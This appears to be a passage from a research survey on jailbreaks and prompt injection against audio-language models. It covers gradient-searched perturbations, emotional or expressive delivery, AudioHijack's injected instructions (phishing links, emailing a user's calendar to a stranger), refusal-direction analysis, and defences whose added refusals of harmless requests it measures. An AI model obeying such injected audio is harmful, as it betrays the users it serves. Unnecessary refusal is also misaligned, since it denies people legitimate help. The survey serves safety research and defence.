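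Whisper is relevant here because SALMONN uses its encoder to process speech. But Whisper can also transcribe words that nobody spoke, as when it transcribed silence as "you" in the same study, so coherent words in a transcript are weak evidence that the language model received a message. The perturbations with strict limits are better evidence against a purely verbal explanation, because the attack succeeded on 7% to 40% of requests while the transcripts stayed correct and harmless. A person could read the hostile transcripts aloud to test whether the words explain the attack's success. If the readings worked much less well than the altered recordings, the words could not be the main cause.

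### AUDIOJAILBREAK and the bystander

AUDIOJAILBREAK covers two attackers whose goals call for different measures of success. In the main experiments, the jailbreaker wants a harmful answer, while the bystander wants the model to begin its answer with a fixed, rude refusal. Chen and colleagues count the bystander's attack as a jailbreak, but it is closer to sabotage of the service.

The bystander's attack worked nearly every time on all eight continuous models when the attacker had access to the weights and ran a new search for each sound. In most versions of the attack, a half-second sound was enough. The jailbreaker's results varied more. On LLaMA-Omni, for example, no version of the attack succeeded on more than 64% of requests in ten tries. Chen and colleagues suggest that forcing a model to produce one short phrase is easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, and that safety training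 seldom covers the short-phrase attack.

The bystander's perturbation can be any size within the range of valid audio. The attack disguises its purpose by starting from music, everyday sounds or harmless speech, or by speeding up spoken instructions. Thirty listeners judged jailbreakers' recordings, and in about 90% of responses to the versions with music or sound effects, they judged that the audio contained no instruction. They were not asked whether it sounded strange, so the test shows that they missed the attack's meaning but not that they would have ignored the sound.

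### Text and audio together

A jailbreaker who can submit both text and audio can optimise both. Krishnan and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with an attack called JAMA, which adds a string of text tokens to a harmful written request and pairs it with a perturbed recording. At each step, JAMA adjusts the audio along its gradient, then uses the text gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and keeps the combination with the lowest loss.

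Each attack was fitted to eight AdvBench requests and tested on 480 others, and the process was repeated five times with different random seeds. The four models were Audio Flamingo 3, Gemma 3n and Qwen2.5-Omni (all 2025) and Qwen2-Audio (2024). Text-only attacks were generally stronger than audio-only attacks. With 16 added tokens, text-only attacks succeeded on 90.9% of requests for Qwen2-Audio and 59% for Qwen2.5-Omni. For Gemma 3n, even a much longer string succeeded on only 3.0%. Perturbed music worked better than perturbed speech, perhaps because music covers a wider range of frequencies or because the words in speech distracted the model.

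Krishnan and colleagues report that the joint attack had 1.5 to 20 times the success rate of attacks on one input. The larger ratios depend on low starting rates, since a rate can rise twentyfold only from 5% or less. On Qwen2-Audio, the starting rate was 90.9%, so even a perfect attack could reach only 1.1 times that. The results for Gemma 3n are more interesting, because the joint attack worked even though the text attack failed and the audio attack had only a weak effect.

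The text-only attack had no audio input, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues found that silence or random noise could raise the rate of harmful answers on some older models, so any recording might have strengthened the text attack a little. Testing the text attack with the same music, unperturbed, would separate the effect of having audio from the effect of optimising it.

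Optimising the text first and the audio afterwards took a quarter to a sixth of the computing time of the joint attack. Its success rate was about 10 percentage points lower on average, but the gap narrowed with longer text and audio. Sometimes the sequential attack did better, possibly because the search no longer had to reconcile conflicting changes to the two inputs. A safety tester could therefore use the faster sequential attack on most models and the joint attack only where it fails.

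The study also argues that the text and audio attacks exploit partly independent weaknesses. As evidence, it reports that a simple classifier used the model's internal representations to identify, with 99% accuracy, whether an input contained the text attack, the audio attack, both or neither. But inputs that differ this much would probably have distinguishable representations even if both attacks weakened refusal in the same way. The combined attack's success on Gemma 3n is stronger evidence for partly independent weaknesses.

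### Third-party injection with AudioHijack

AudioHijack, from April 2026, is the most thorough study of gradient search for audio prompt injection. Its perturbation makes the model begin its answer with text the attacker chose. If that text contains an instruction, the model tends to act on it as though the user had given it.

Chen and colleagues found that in failed attacks, the model gave more attention to the user's words than to the adversarial audio. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. They therefore fitted each perturbation to 100 user instructions and added a term to the loss that rewards attention to the audio. On Voxtral Mini (2025), perturbations fitted to one context produced the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of new contexts. Fitting to many instructions kept the rate above 77%, and the attention term added 1 to 14 percentage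 points.

The tests covered thirteen open models and 100 unseen instructions for each target. Average attack success rates were 84% to 94% across five kinds of misbehaviour, from claiming that the recording was empty to giving the user a phishing link. Only three of the models supported tool use, and for attacks that triggered unauthorised tool use, the averages were 79% to 96%. Voxtral Mini best resisted the most dangerous attack, which made the model read the user's calendar and email it to a stranger, but the attack still succeeded 59% of the time. The model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which stopped many of the attacks.

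Longer recordings are also somewhat harder to attack. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording worked 97% of the time on Gemma 3n, but altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording worked only 58% of the time. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. Preparing the ten-minute attack took under two hours on two graphics processors, so the extra effort would not deter a determined attacker.

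AudioHijack disguises the perturbation by shaping it like a room's echo instead of adding noise. On speech, the difference from the reference recording was about 29 decibels below the signal, compared with 22 for the better of two methods that add noise. But the reference was a version of the original that already had an echo, so the figure leaves out most of the change a listener might notice. The study calls its audio imperceptible but involved no human listeners. People might well accept a slight echo in a meeting recording, but that still needs testing.

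### Defences against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues first used the prompt to warn the model about injection and give it examples. For most kinds of misbehaviour on Voxtral Mini, this lowered the attack success rate by less than 7 points. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. This check mostly missed unnecessary refusals and false claims that the recording was empty, because such answers look like ordinary responses.

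They also tried to detect attacks by checking whether a small change to the input disrupted them. Detectors that hid some of the audio tokens had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks an altered recording as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Detectors that distorted the waveform had an AUC below 0.6, although this method had worked against older attacks on speech recognisers.

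The best detector examined how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's words. It found 93% of the attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. If the test had equal numbers of altered and clean recordings, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, about 95% of its alarms would be false in a service where one recording in 1,000 was an attack.

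An attacker can also adapt to this detector by rewarding attention less strongly. The detector then caught only 69% of the attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 points. Chen and colleagues rightly treat attention as one signal to combine with others. A detector trained on the adapted attacks might catch more of them, but they did not report such a test.

### Transfer to closed models

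AudioHijack tested three commercial voice agents. The table shows how often audio made using open models got the agents to behave as the attacker intended.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
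| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These results do not show that the attack works on closed models in general. Two of the agents are hosted versions of the models the attackers used to make the sounds, and Voxtral Small shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini. Chen and colleagues also sent only sounds that had already succeeded on the open model, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower. They acknowledge that transfer between model families remains poor.

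Microsoft replied that deployed products add further layers of protection. This is a fair limit on the result, since the tests used simple agents rather than finished products, but it does not establish how well those layers work. Requiring confirmation before every email would probably stop the calendar attack, while a general filter for harmful content might miss it because the email contains nothing offensive.

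The AUDIOJAILBREAK study tested transfer between unrelated models. Sounds made on other models succeeded at least once in ten tries on 35% to 57.5% of requests to Mini-Omni (2024), but on only 0% to 4% of requests to Qwen2-Audio. Some of the high rates come from very few requests, because the study left out those that a model would answer anyway. For instance, the rates for SALMONN are all 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, which suggests that only three requests remained.

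Transferred sounds never produced a harmful answer from GPT-4o-Audio (2024). The study's 13% to 34% figures are for the bystander's attack and give the share of user requests for which the model produced the rude phrase at least once in ten tries. In this version, the sound also included a spoken instruction to say the phrase, so the model may sometimes have just followed that instruction. Chen and colleagues mention that some of these recordings worked without any perturbation, but don't report a no-perturbation baseline for GPT-4o-Audio. AdvWave's perturbations also transferred poorly from SpeechGPT to GPT-4o's speech interface, and its near-perfect result there came from its separate black-box attack.

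The strongest counter-evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who re-ran AUDIOJAILBREAK for JALMBench and found that it succeeded only 1.71% of the time on Qwen2-Audio. The original study reports 83.6% when the attacker optimises each sound on that model. The 1.71% rate is also below the 7.3% that JALMBench reports for plain spoken requests, so the perturbation may have made the requests harder to understand.

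The re-run's 1.71% success rate is close to the original study's result for sounds transferred to Qwen2-Audio, which succeeded on at most 1.8% of individual tries. The two studies would agree if the re-run used sounds made on another model, but if it optimised them on Qwen2-Audio itself, the original result failed to replicate. Either way, the high white-box rates are a poor guide to what someone could achieve by reusing a finished sound. AdvWave's white-box form performed much better in the same benchmark.

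### Compression, loudspeakers and rooms

A perturbation must also still work after the audio is transmitted to the model. MP3 and AAC compression discard detail that people barely notice, which might include the perturbation. In the AUDIOJAILBREAK tests, compression and added noise weakened the jailbreaker's attack, though it still succeeded on more than 20% of requests in ten tries. The bystander's attack stayed above 90% success. Its perturbation can be as large as the attacker likes, so compression is less likely to remove it.

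Rooms are harder to handle because walls reflect the sound, so the microphone picks up many delayed copies. A room's impulse response $r$ is the recording that a very short click would produce there. Playing a sound $x$ in the room produces approximately $x * r$, where $*$ is convolution, the sum of the delayed and weakened copies. An attacker can minimize the average loss over many simulated rooms, just as a universal attack averages over requests.

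Chen and colleagues tested this with smart speakers and a phone in a 10-by-4-metre room. The bystander's attack on Qwen-Audio never worked when the search left out simulated rooms, even though the perturbation had no size limit. When the search included simulated rooms, the attack succeeded at least once in ten tries on 100% of user requests in one arrangement of the speakers and 70% in another. Across eight models, the average success rate per try fell from 78% at one metre to 60% at two and 37% at three.

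The decline is plausible, but the numbers are strangely regular. Six of the eight models lost exactly 16 points between one and two metres, then exactly 24 between two and three. Separate recordings and models with different encoders would normally produce more variation. Repeating the test independently in several rooms would be more useful than running more tests of the same kind in this one.

*I am bad* found that playing its adversarial sounds through a speaker and recording them on a phone reduced success more than filtering, noise removal or any other damage it tested, though many of the sounds still worked to some extent. It had not optimised them for playback in a room. Some attackers shift sounds close to or beyond the upper limit of human hearing, a technique that depends on how particular speakers and microphones behave.

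AudioHijack's tests used digital files and no loudspeakers. This matches an attack in which a user uploads a doctored recording, but in a live meeting the attacker's voice would also pass through a microphone, noise suppression and the calling software's compression. The echo-like perturbation might survive this processing better than added noise, or the software might remove it as ordinary reverberation. Playing the altered audio through several common meeting programs, with an unaltered recording as a control, would show how much of the laboratory success rate remains.

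## Why a change of sound can weaken refusal

A model may answer a request it would normally refuse when the sound changes, for at least four possible reasons. The model may mishear the request. It may understand the request but refuse speech less readily than text. The particular sound may shift the model's internal state away from the states that lead to refusal. Or the sound may do nothing, and the attack may succeed only because it makes more attempts. Several of these explanations can apply to the same attack, but they predict different results.

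| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Mishearing | The same sound also spoils answers to harmless requests, and many answers that aren't refusals miss the point of the harmful one |
| Weaker refusal for speech | A neutral voice already gets more harmful answers than writing does |
| Shifted internal state | Delivery matters even when the words and the number of attempts are fixed, and undoing the shift restores refusal |
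| Extra attempts | Submitting the unchanged request equally often works just as well |

### Mishearing and understanding

Mishearing explains missing refusals better than it explains harmful answers. If a model misses the key word in a harmful request, nothing it heard would trigger a refusal, but it also lacks the information it needs to answer. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested nine models on harmless spoken requests. On average, the models carried out 70.9% of requests in a single language and 55.7% of those that mixed two languages other than English. Refusals rose only from 24.6% to 27.3%, while replies that neither refused nor complied rose from 4.6% to 16.7% and accounted for most of the drop. If the requests had been harmful, a check for refusal phrases would have counted those replies as successful attacks.

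The acoustic interference attack cannot depend on mishearing the request, because the request is in writing.

*Safety for Whom?* separates poor understanding from weak refusal by checking whether a model understood a harmful spoken request as well as whether it refused. No open model understood more than about half of the requests. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview (2025) understood 70.7% but answered half, and most of its unsafe answers were to requests it had understood, so its main problem was weak refusal. This doesn't establish that speech caused the weakness, since a model can also understand a written request and answer it anyway.

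### The same words in six deliveries

The prosody study by Qian and Li is the best evidence that delivery matters, because it compares deliveries using the same words and one attempt each. It tested neutral, panicked, angry, commanding, fast and whispered voices and equalised their loudness. An answer counted as harmful only if two of three automatic judges agreed and it contained more than 50 tokens of substantive harmful content.

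On Qwen2-Audio (2024), 4 of the 95 requests succeeded in neutral speech, the same number as in writing, so speech by itself did not weaken the model's refusal. With altered voices, the number ranged from 28 for the whisper to 38 for the panicked voice.

No single acoustic property accounts for the rise. Pitch varied 2.4 times as much in the panicked voice as in the neutral one, but only about 0.4 times as much in the whisper. The fast voice spoke 235 words a minute, while the commanding voice was slower than the neutral one. Qian and Li suggest that emotional speech may have been rare in safety training, or that the model may treat distress as a crisis that calls for help. The attack succeeded most often on requests about self-harm (10 of 15), which fits the crisis explanation, but the whisper and the fast voice fit the training explanation better.

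The commanding voice belonged to a different synthetic speaker. Leaving it out lowers the number of requests for which at least one delivery got past the model's refusal from 44 to 40, so the change of speaker matters little.

Qian and Li also compared emotional delivery with emotional wording. Emotional wording in a flat voice succeeded on 11 requests, emotional delivery of neutral wording on 44, and both together on 48. The 44 equals the total for all six deliveries, so emotional delivery probably had six attempts per request, while emotional wording may have had only one. But even with a single attempt, the weakest of the five non-neutral deliveries succeeded on 28 requests, compared with 11 for emotional wording.

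The results on other models are much less convincing because they compare six deliveries of a request with one plain attempt. The middle column estimates the success rate of six plain attempts as $1-(1-p)^6$, where $p$ is the higher of the rates reported for written requests and neutral speech. This estimate is an upper limit because some requests are harder than others.

| Model | Plain request, one attempt | Plain request, six attempts, at most | Six deliveries |
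|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 4.2% | 22.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 2.1% | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 3.4% | 18.7% | 21.2% |
| SALMONN (2023) | 7.2% | 36.1% | 39.8% |

On every model except Qwen2-Audio, repeating the plain request might have worked nearly as well as changing how it sounded. A control experiment by Yu and colleagues also found that tone had little effect on GPT-4o. Explicit harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time in writing, 6% in a plain voice and 6% in an authoritative one. Changing tone alone succeeded less than 10% of the time on all the models they tested. The two studies are consistent if Qwen2-Audio is atypical.

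Human recordings add a little support. Three speakers coached to sound panicked succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings, and commanding readings succeeded in 19 of 60. Qian and Li do not report results for neutral readings by the same people, so these rates have no proper baseline.

### What a refusal direction is

At each layer, a language model represents its input as vectors with thousands of entries. Researchers can collect the vectors for requests the model refused and for requests it answered, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction:

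$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}} \rVert}$$

Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with an average of $(5, 4)$ for refused requests and $(1, 1)$ for answered ones. The difference is $(4, 3)$, which has length 5, so $r = (0.8, 0.6)$. We find how far a state $h$ lies along this direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives $h \cdot r = 0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$.

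| State | Vector | Position along $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average refused request | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| Average answered request | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| A harmful written request | (5.5, 1) | 5.0 |
| The same request with sound A | (3.5, 0) | 2.8 |
| The same request with sound B | (2.5, 5) | 5.0 |

The midpoint between the two averages is 3.9. The state for the written request lies on the refusal side, and sound A moves it to the other side. Sound B moves the state more than twice as far, but at right angles to $r$, so its position along $r$ does not change. On this account, a sound can change the model's state a great deal without affecting refusal.

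Researchers can test whether the direction affects refusal by removing it. Subtracting $5.0 \times (0.8, 0.6)$ from the written request's state leaves $(1.5, -2)$, whose position along $r$ is zero. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed the direction at every layer of several text models, which then stopped refusing many harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

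Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although pushing a model along any of them had broadly similar effects. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. According to *AEGIS* (2026), how this happens in audio jailbreaks remains poorly understood.

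*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) similarly measures two directions, one for refusal in text and one for the shift when the same content arrives in a different form. A shift common to all speech would support the idea that refusal is weaker for speech, while one that depends on the voice would support the idea that particular sounds move the model's internal state.

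### Copying states between runs

Activation patching tests whether a change in a model's internal states caused its answer, which observing the change alone cannot establish. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher saves internal states from one run of a model and uses them to overwrite the corresponding states in a run on a different input. If copying states from the run on the written request into the run with sound A brings back the refusal, the copied states must contain something that matters for refusing.

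Copying the complete state at one layer will always reproduce the other run's next word, because the remaining layers compute it from that state alone. An informative test instead copies a small part of the state and compares the effect with that of copying an equally large but irrelevant part. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the choice of method and measure can change the conclusion.

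In the acoustic interference study, Wang and colleagues looked for a shift in three ways. They first measured the refusal margin, which is how much higher the model scores words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry", than words that begin a compliant answer, such as "sure". Adding sound lowered this margin in every group of texts. They then computed a refusal direction from text-only runs at every fourth layer. With sound, the model's internal states did not shift in the early layers but moved strongly away from refusal in the late ones. Finally, they copied states from the run with sound into the text-only run, which made the margin collapse. Copying text-only states into the run with sound restored it.

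These results fit the idea of a shifted internal state, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Wang and colleagues present them in graphs, and don't give effect sizes or name the model in the text. They also don't describe a control with silence or an ordinary voice, so any audio at all may cause the shift. The last layers of a model that is about to comply will reflect that, so the late shift could be a sign of the changed answer rather than its cause. If the patching copied most of the internal state, it was almost certain to succeed.

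The refusal margin fell for all three groups of texts, but adding sound made the strong texts succeed less often. A lower tendency to refuse cannot explain that drop. Regression to the mean could explain it, and so could sounds that make answers less complete, since only a rating of 10 counted as a success.

Qian and Li ran a similar analysis on Qwen2-Audio with a separate set of 200 examples. Neutral speech averaged +0.42 along the refusal direction, compared with −0.31 for panicked, −0.24 for commanding and −0.18 for fast speech. All three shifts go the expected way, but a larger shift didn't always mean a higher success rate. Fast speech shifted less than commanding speech but succeeded slightly more often.

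Qian and Li then patched one attention head, a small component of a layer, which they chose because it separated harmful from refused cases and responded to panic. Restoring its normal activity reduced harmful answers, while random patching had little effect. This is a better control than the interference study describes, although they give no effect sizes and call the analysis exploratory. Their search covered 28 layers with 28 heads each, but the October 2026 audit discussed below lists 32 layers for the same model. The search may have skipped part of the model, or the description may be wrong.

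### The refusal direction in five audio-language models

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, asked whether a model's refusal of harmful speech depends on its audio components or on the text model inside it. They took 588 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same subject, and had a synthesiser read them all. At several points in each model, they computed the direction from harmless to harmful requests, removed it, and measured the effect on categories of harm that they had left out when computing the direction. (For Audio Flamingo 3, they computed and tested the direction on the same 41 requests.)

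Their measure was

$$G = \log\frac{P(\text{first word opens a refusal})}{P(\text{first word opens a compliant answer})}$$

using short fixed lists of opening words. On Qwen2.5-Omni (2025), $G$ averaged 6.85 for harmful requests, so refusal openings were about 940 times as likely as compliant ones. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered $G$ by 7.10, which made compliant openings slightly more likely. Removing the corresponding direction where the audio enters the language model changed $G$ by only 0.013, about as little as removing a random direction. The effect grew from layer 14 to a peak at layer 17, then faded slowly.

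The effect of 7.10 at layer 16 may only partly reflect harmfulness. The harmful requests were ordinary commands, while the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction partly separates two styles of sentence. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect shrank to 1.79, still far larger than the 0.03 at layer 8.

Foo and Lee could tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8, but removing the direction there had almost no effect. Finding information in a model's state is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it at that point. This is another reason to be cautious about studies that only measure how far a state has moved.

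A direction computed from written requests had 99% as much effect on spoken ones as the direction computed from speech. In the reverse test, the figure was 73%. Refusal in speech thus seems to rely largely on what the model learned from text. The model may apply that learning to speech through an internal transcript. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) recovered spoken words from the middle layers of three speech models, and Billa found that erasing such text-like information made accuracy collapse. If refusal depended only on an internal transcript, tone would hardly matter. Running the six deliveries on both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio would be a good test, since Ultravox behaves more like a cascade.

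Removing the direction had very different effects on what the five models wrote.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | $G$ before | Change in $G$ | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral Mini (2025) | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox (2024) | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
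| DeSTA2.5 (2025) | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Subtracting the change from the starting value leaves about 5.4 for Ultravox and 2.2 for DeSTA2.5. Both values still favour refusal, while the other three models end below zero. This probably explains much of the difference, although Foo and Lee warn that the two columns come from separate runs. The first word also does not always predict the full answer. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of $G$ matched a judge's verdict for 81% of 180 answers.

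The study identified a part of the model that refusal depends on. It did not test any jailbreaks, and it does not show whether panic, echo or an unusual voice changes that part.

### AdvWave's perturbation by frequency and layer

An expressive voice and a computed perturbation may weaken refusal in different ways. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied AdvWave-P, a variant of AdvWave that adds a faint perturbation to the whole recording. (They are a different team from those behind AUDIOJAILBREAK and AudioHijack.) On Qwen2-Audio, AdvWave-P raised the attack success rate on 520 AdvBench requests from 0.8% to 76.7%.

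Chen and colleagues removed the perturbation from one frequency band at a time and left the speech untouched. Removing it from the highest of eight bands cut the success rate to 5.4%, but this may reflect how much of the perturbation's energy that band contained rather than its frequency. Bands with more of the energy tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When the researchers redrew the bands to contain equal energy, removing any one of them cut the success rate to between 7% and 16%. With sixteen narrower bands, removing one near the top again had an unusually large effect, but that test had no matched control.

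The perturbation therefore seems to work as a whole. In a pilot with 20 requests, perturbations recomputed to use a random half of the frequencies still succeeded 86% of the time on average, so the attack can work without many of the frequencies if the attacker recomputes the perturbation for the rest.

Removing a band also changed the model's internal state. After controlling for the band's energy, larger changes were associated with a higher chance that the attack failed. The coefficient for this association rose from 0.63 where the audio enters the language model to 0.93 at layer 30 of 32. This is a correlation, and the patching experiment did not identify a layer that causes the jailbreak.

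For that experiment, the team took 12 recordings with one band of the perturbation removed and copied in the audio states from the full attack, one layer at a time. This restored the jailbreak in 83% of cases at the language model's input, 33% at layer 12 and none from layer 18 on. Removing a less important band as a control gave similar results. By the later layers, the positions after the audio had already taken in information from the weakened recording, so replacing the audio states came too late. With 12 recordings, zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

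### Combining the results

The interference study points to late layers and Foo and Lee to the middle and later ones, while the AdvWave-P patching works only in the early layers. The last two results may differ because Foo and Lee removed a direction at every position in the input, whereas Chen and colleagues replaced only the audio positions. Both results make sense if information about the audio moves to the positions where the model prepares its answer by about halfway through the layers, and refusal depends on it there in later layers. The evidence comes from two different models, so this is only a plausible reading.

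The cause of the weaker refusal is less settled. On Qwen2-Audio, the prosody results show that neither extra attempts nor a general weakness to speech is enough to explain it. Mishearing is also unlikely, because an attack counted as successful only if the model gave a substantive harmful answer. A shifted internal state is the best remaining explanation, but only one exploratory analysis supports it directly. For the acoustic interference attack, extra attempts could still explain much of the success.

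Foo and Lee's method could provide a sharper test of whether panicked speech weakens refusal by shifting the model's state along the refusal direction. After removing that direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni, they restored each request's original position along it, which is a single number, and recovered 95% of the lost margin. One could record this number for a request in neutral speech, then set the position to that number when the same request is spoken in a panicked voice, leaving the rest of the model's state unchanged. If this restored refusals and the same edit along a random direction did not, the shift along the refusal direction would be the likely cause.

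It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial systems. Testing internal states requires a model's weights, and most of the models in these studies have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Even among these small models, the share of refusals that became harmful answers when the direction was removed ranged from none to 75%. Some of the models also refuse too rarely to be useful for testing. Foo and Lee excluded LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost nothing, and Chen and colleagues found that it answered 41% of harmful requests without any perturbation, which left little room to measure an effect. Outside researchers can still compare deliveries on a closed model by giving each the same number of attempts, but only the developer can check whether the internal state changes in the same way.

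## Defences and what they cost ordinary users

Judging a defence requires measuring both the attack success rate and the benign refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. A system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Developers can defend a system by checking a recording before it reaches the model, altering the sound, changing the model's internal states or training, checking the answer, or limiting repeated attempts.

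### A guard and a defensive prompt on ten models

Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison of ten open models with two defences. One was an input guard called VoiceSHIELD, a small separate model that checks each recording and returns a fixed refusal if it classifies the recording as malicious. The other was a defensive prompt, a written instruction to answer harmless requests normally, even on sensitive topics, and to refuse harmful ones briefly.

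| Attack | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful speech) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Literal text jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Content dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Manner of speaking, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Waveform edits, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of the six rows above | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
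| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The guard nearly eliminated literal jailbreaks but barely affected the search over manners of speaking, largely because of how it was trained. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *VoiceSHIELD-Small* how their company, Emvo, built the guard. A small classifier averages the vectors that Whisper's encoder produces for a clip and uses the result to decide whether the clip is malicious. All the training clips were in English, and the malicious ones mostly tried to override a voice agent's instructions or extract passwords. Literal jailbreaks use similar language, but most recordings in the search over manners of speaking were translations, which the guard was not trained to recognise.

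In Emvo's own test, the guard caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones, or 0.15%. It did much worse in the survey, where Feng and colleagues' timing data imply that it blocked about 40 of 200 plain requests (100 harmful and 100 harmless). The rise in benign refusals suggests that about 15 of the 40 were harmless. The guard therefore caught only about a quarter of the harmful requests and wrongly blocked about 15% of the harmless ones, roughly 100 times the rate in Emvo's test. The safe clips in that test were requests such as setting a timer, whereas the survey's harmless requests included sensitive subjects.

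The defensive prompt worked better on average, but its effect varied so much between models that a developer can't assume a prompt tested on one will help another. On MiDashengLM (2025), it cut the success rate of the search over manners of speaking from 60% to 23% and raised refusals of harmless requests only from 5% to 14%. On Voxtral Small (2025), it cut that search's success rate from 66% to 5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 51%, and the success rate of content dilution rose from 39% to 50%. MOSS-Audio-4B (2026) refused 56% of harmless requests without a defence and 75% with the prompt, yet the search over manners of speaking succeeded on 22% of harmful requests with the prompt, up from 12%.

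### What the refusal rates mean for 1,000 requests

Of every 1,000 harmless requests like those in the survey, the average model refuses 171 with no defence, 307 with the guard and 461 with the defensive prompt.

Most people's requests are easier to recognise as harmless than requests that resemble harmful ones. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on Qwen2-Audio (2024) with two defensive prompts borrowed from image models, AdaShield and FSD. It tested general audio tasks and harmless lookalikes, which were made by rewriting harmful requests. For example, a question about faking a bank statement became one about obtaining an official copy. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to an invented mixture of 50 lookalikes and 950 general requests.

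| Defence | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused | General requests refused | Refusals per 1,000 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 21.6% | 1.23% | 22 |
| AdaShield | 75.6% | 36.0% | 2.78% | 44 |
| FSD | 90.0% | 63.6% | 2.64% | 57 |

In this mixture, the prompts at least double the number of refusals, but most users would never notice. Many of the extra refusals go to people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. With FSD, the model refuses 32 of the 50 lookalikes, up from 11 without it.

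Lin and colleagues also calculated a balanced score, the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of lookalikes answered. It was 70.2% with no defence, 69.8% with AdaShield and 63.2% with FSD. By this measure, neither prompt made the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and they mostly made it refuse more of both. The score weights the two shares equally, so a developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than an unnecessary refusal might still prefer FSD.

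### Guards that process sound and text together

A text filter misses whatever a transcript leaves out. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that takes in the recording together with any written question. The guard is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fine-tuned on about 8,500 harmful and 1,800 harmless examples. It either labels a recording as harmful or refuses the request before the main model receives it.

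They tested it on SACRED-Bench, their set of overlapping speech, harmful background sounds and dialogues:

| Model (2025) | Overlapping speech | Harmful background sound | Dialogue | All attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.25% | 88.56% | 63.93% | 66.75% | 1.00% |
| SALMONN-Guard | 12.93% | 5.16% | 14.08% | 11.32% | 0.00% |

(The abstract gives SALMONN-Guard's overall rate as about 20%, but the detailed results work out to 11.32%.)

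In the test behind the first two columns, the model judges whether a recording is suitable for some purpose, such as playing to a young child. A wrong yes counts as a successful attack, so these columns do not measure jailbreaks in the usual sense. The false alarm rate comes from 400 harmless recordings, so a model with no false alarms could still have a true rate of up to about 0.7%. These recordings also seem to have been easy to judge, since Qwen2-Audio raised false alarms on only 1.25% of them despite missing nearly every attack.

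SALMONN-Guard did well against two kinds of attack that were absent from its training. Requests with one word spelled aloud succeeded 23.17% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-Omni and never against the guard. Edited recordings succeeded 33% of the time against the original and 3% against the guard. These results are encouraging, but Yang and colleagues report no test on harmless requests with the same spelling or edits, so it is unclear how much the guard responds to harmful content and how much to unusual audio.

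*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) checks a recording's sounds and words separately. One classifier detects children's voices, public figures' voices and sounds such as gunfire directly from the waveform. Whisper transcribes the speech, and a fine-tuned text model checks the words. Written rules combine the scores. For example, a rule might block a recording only if its scores for a child's voice and for sexual content are both above 0.5. An operator can change the rules without retraining any of the models.

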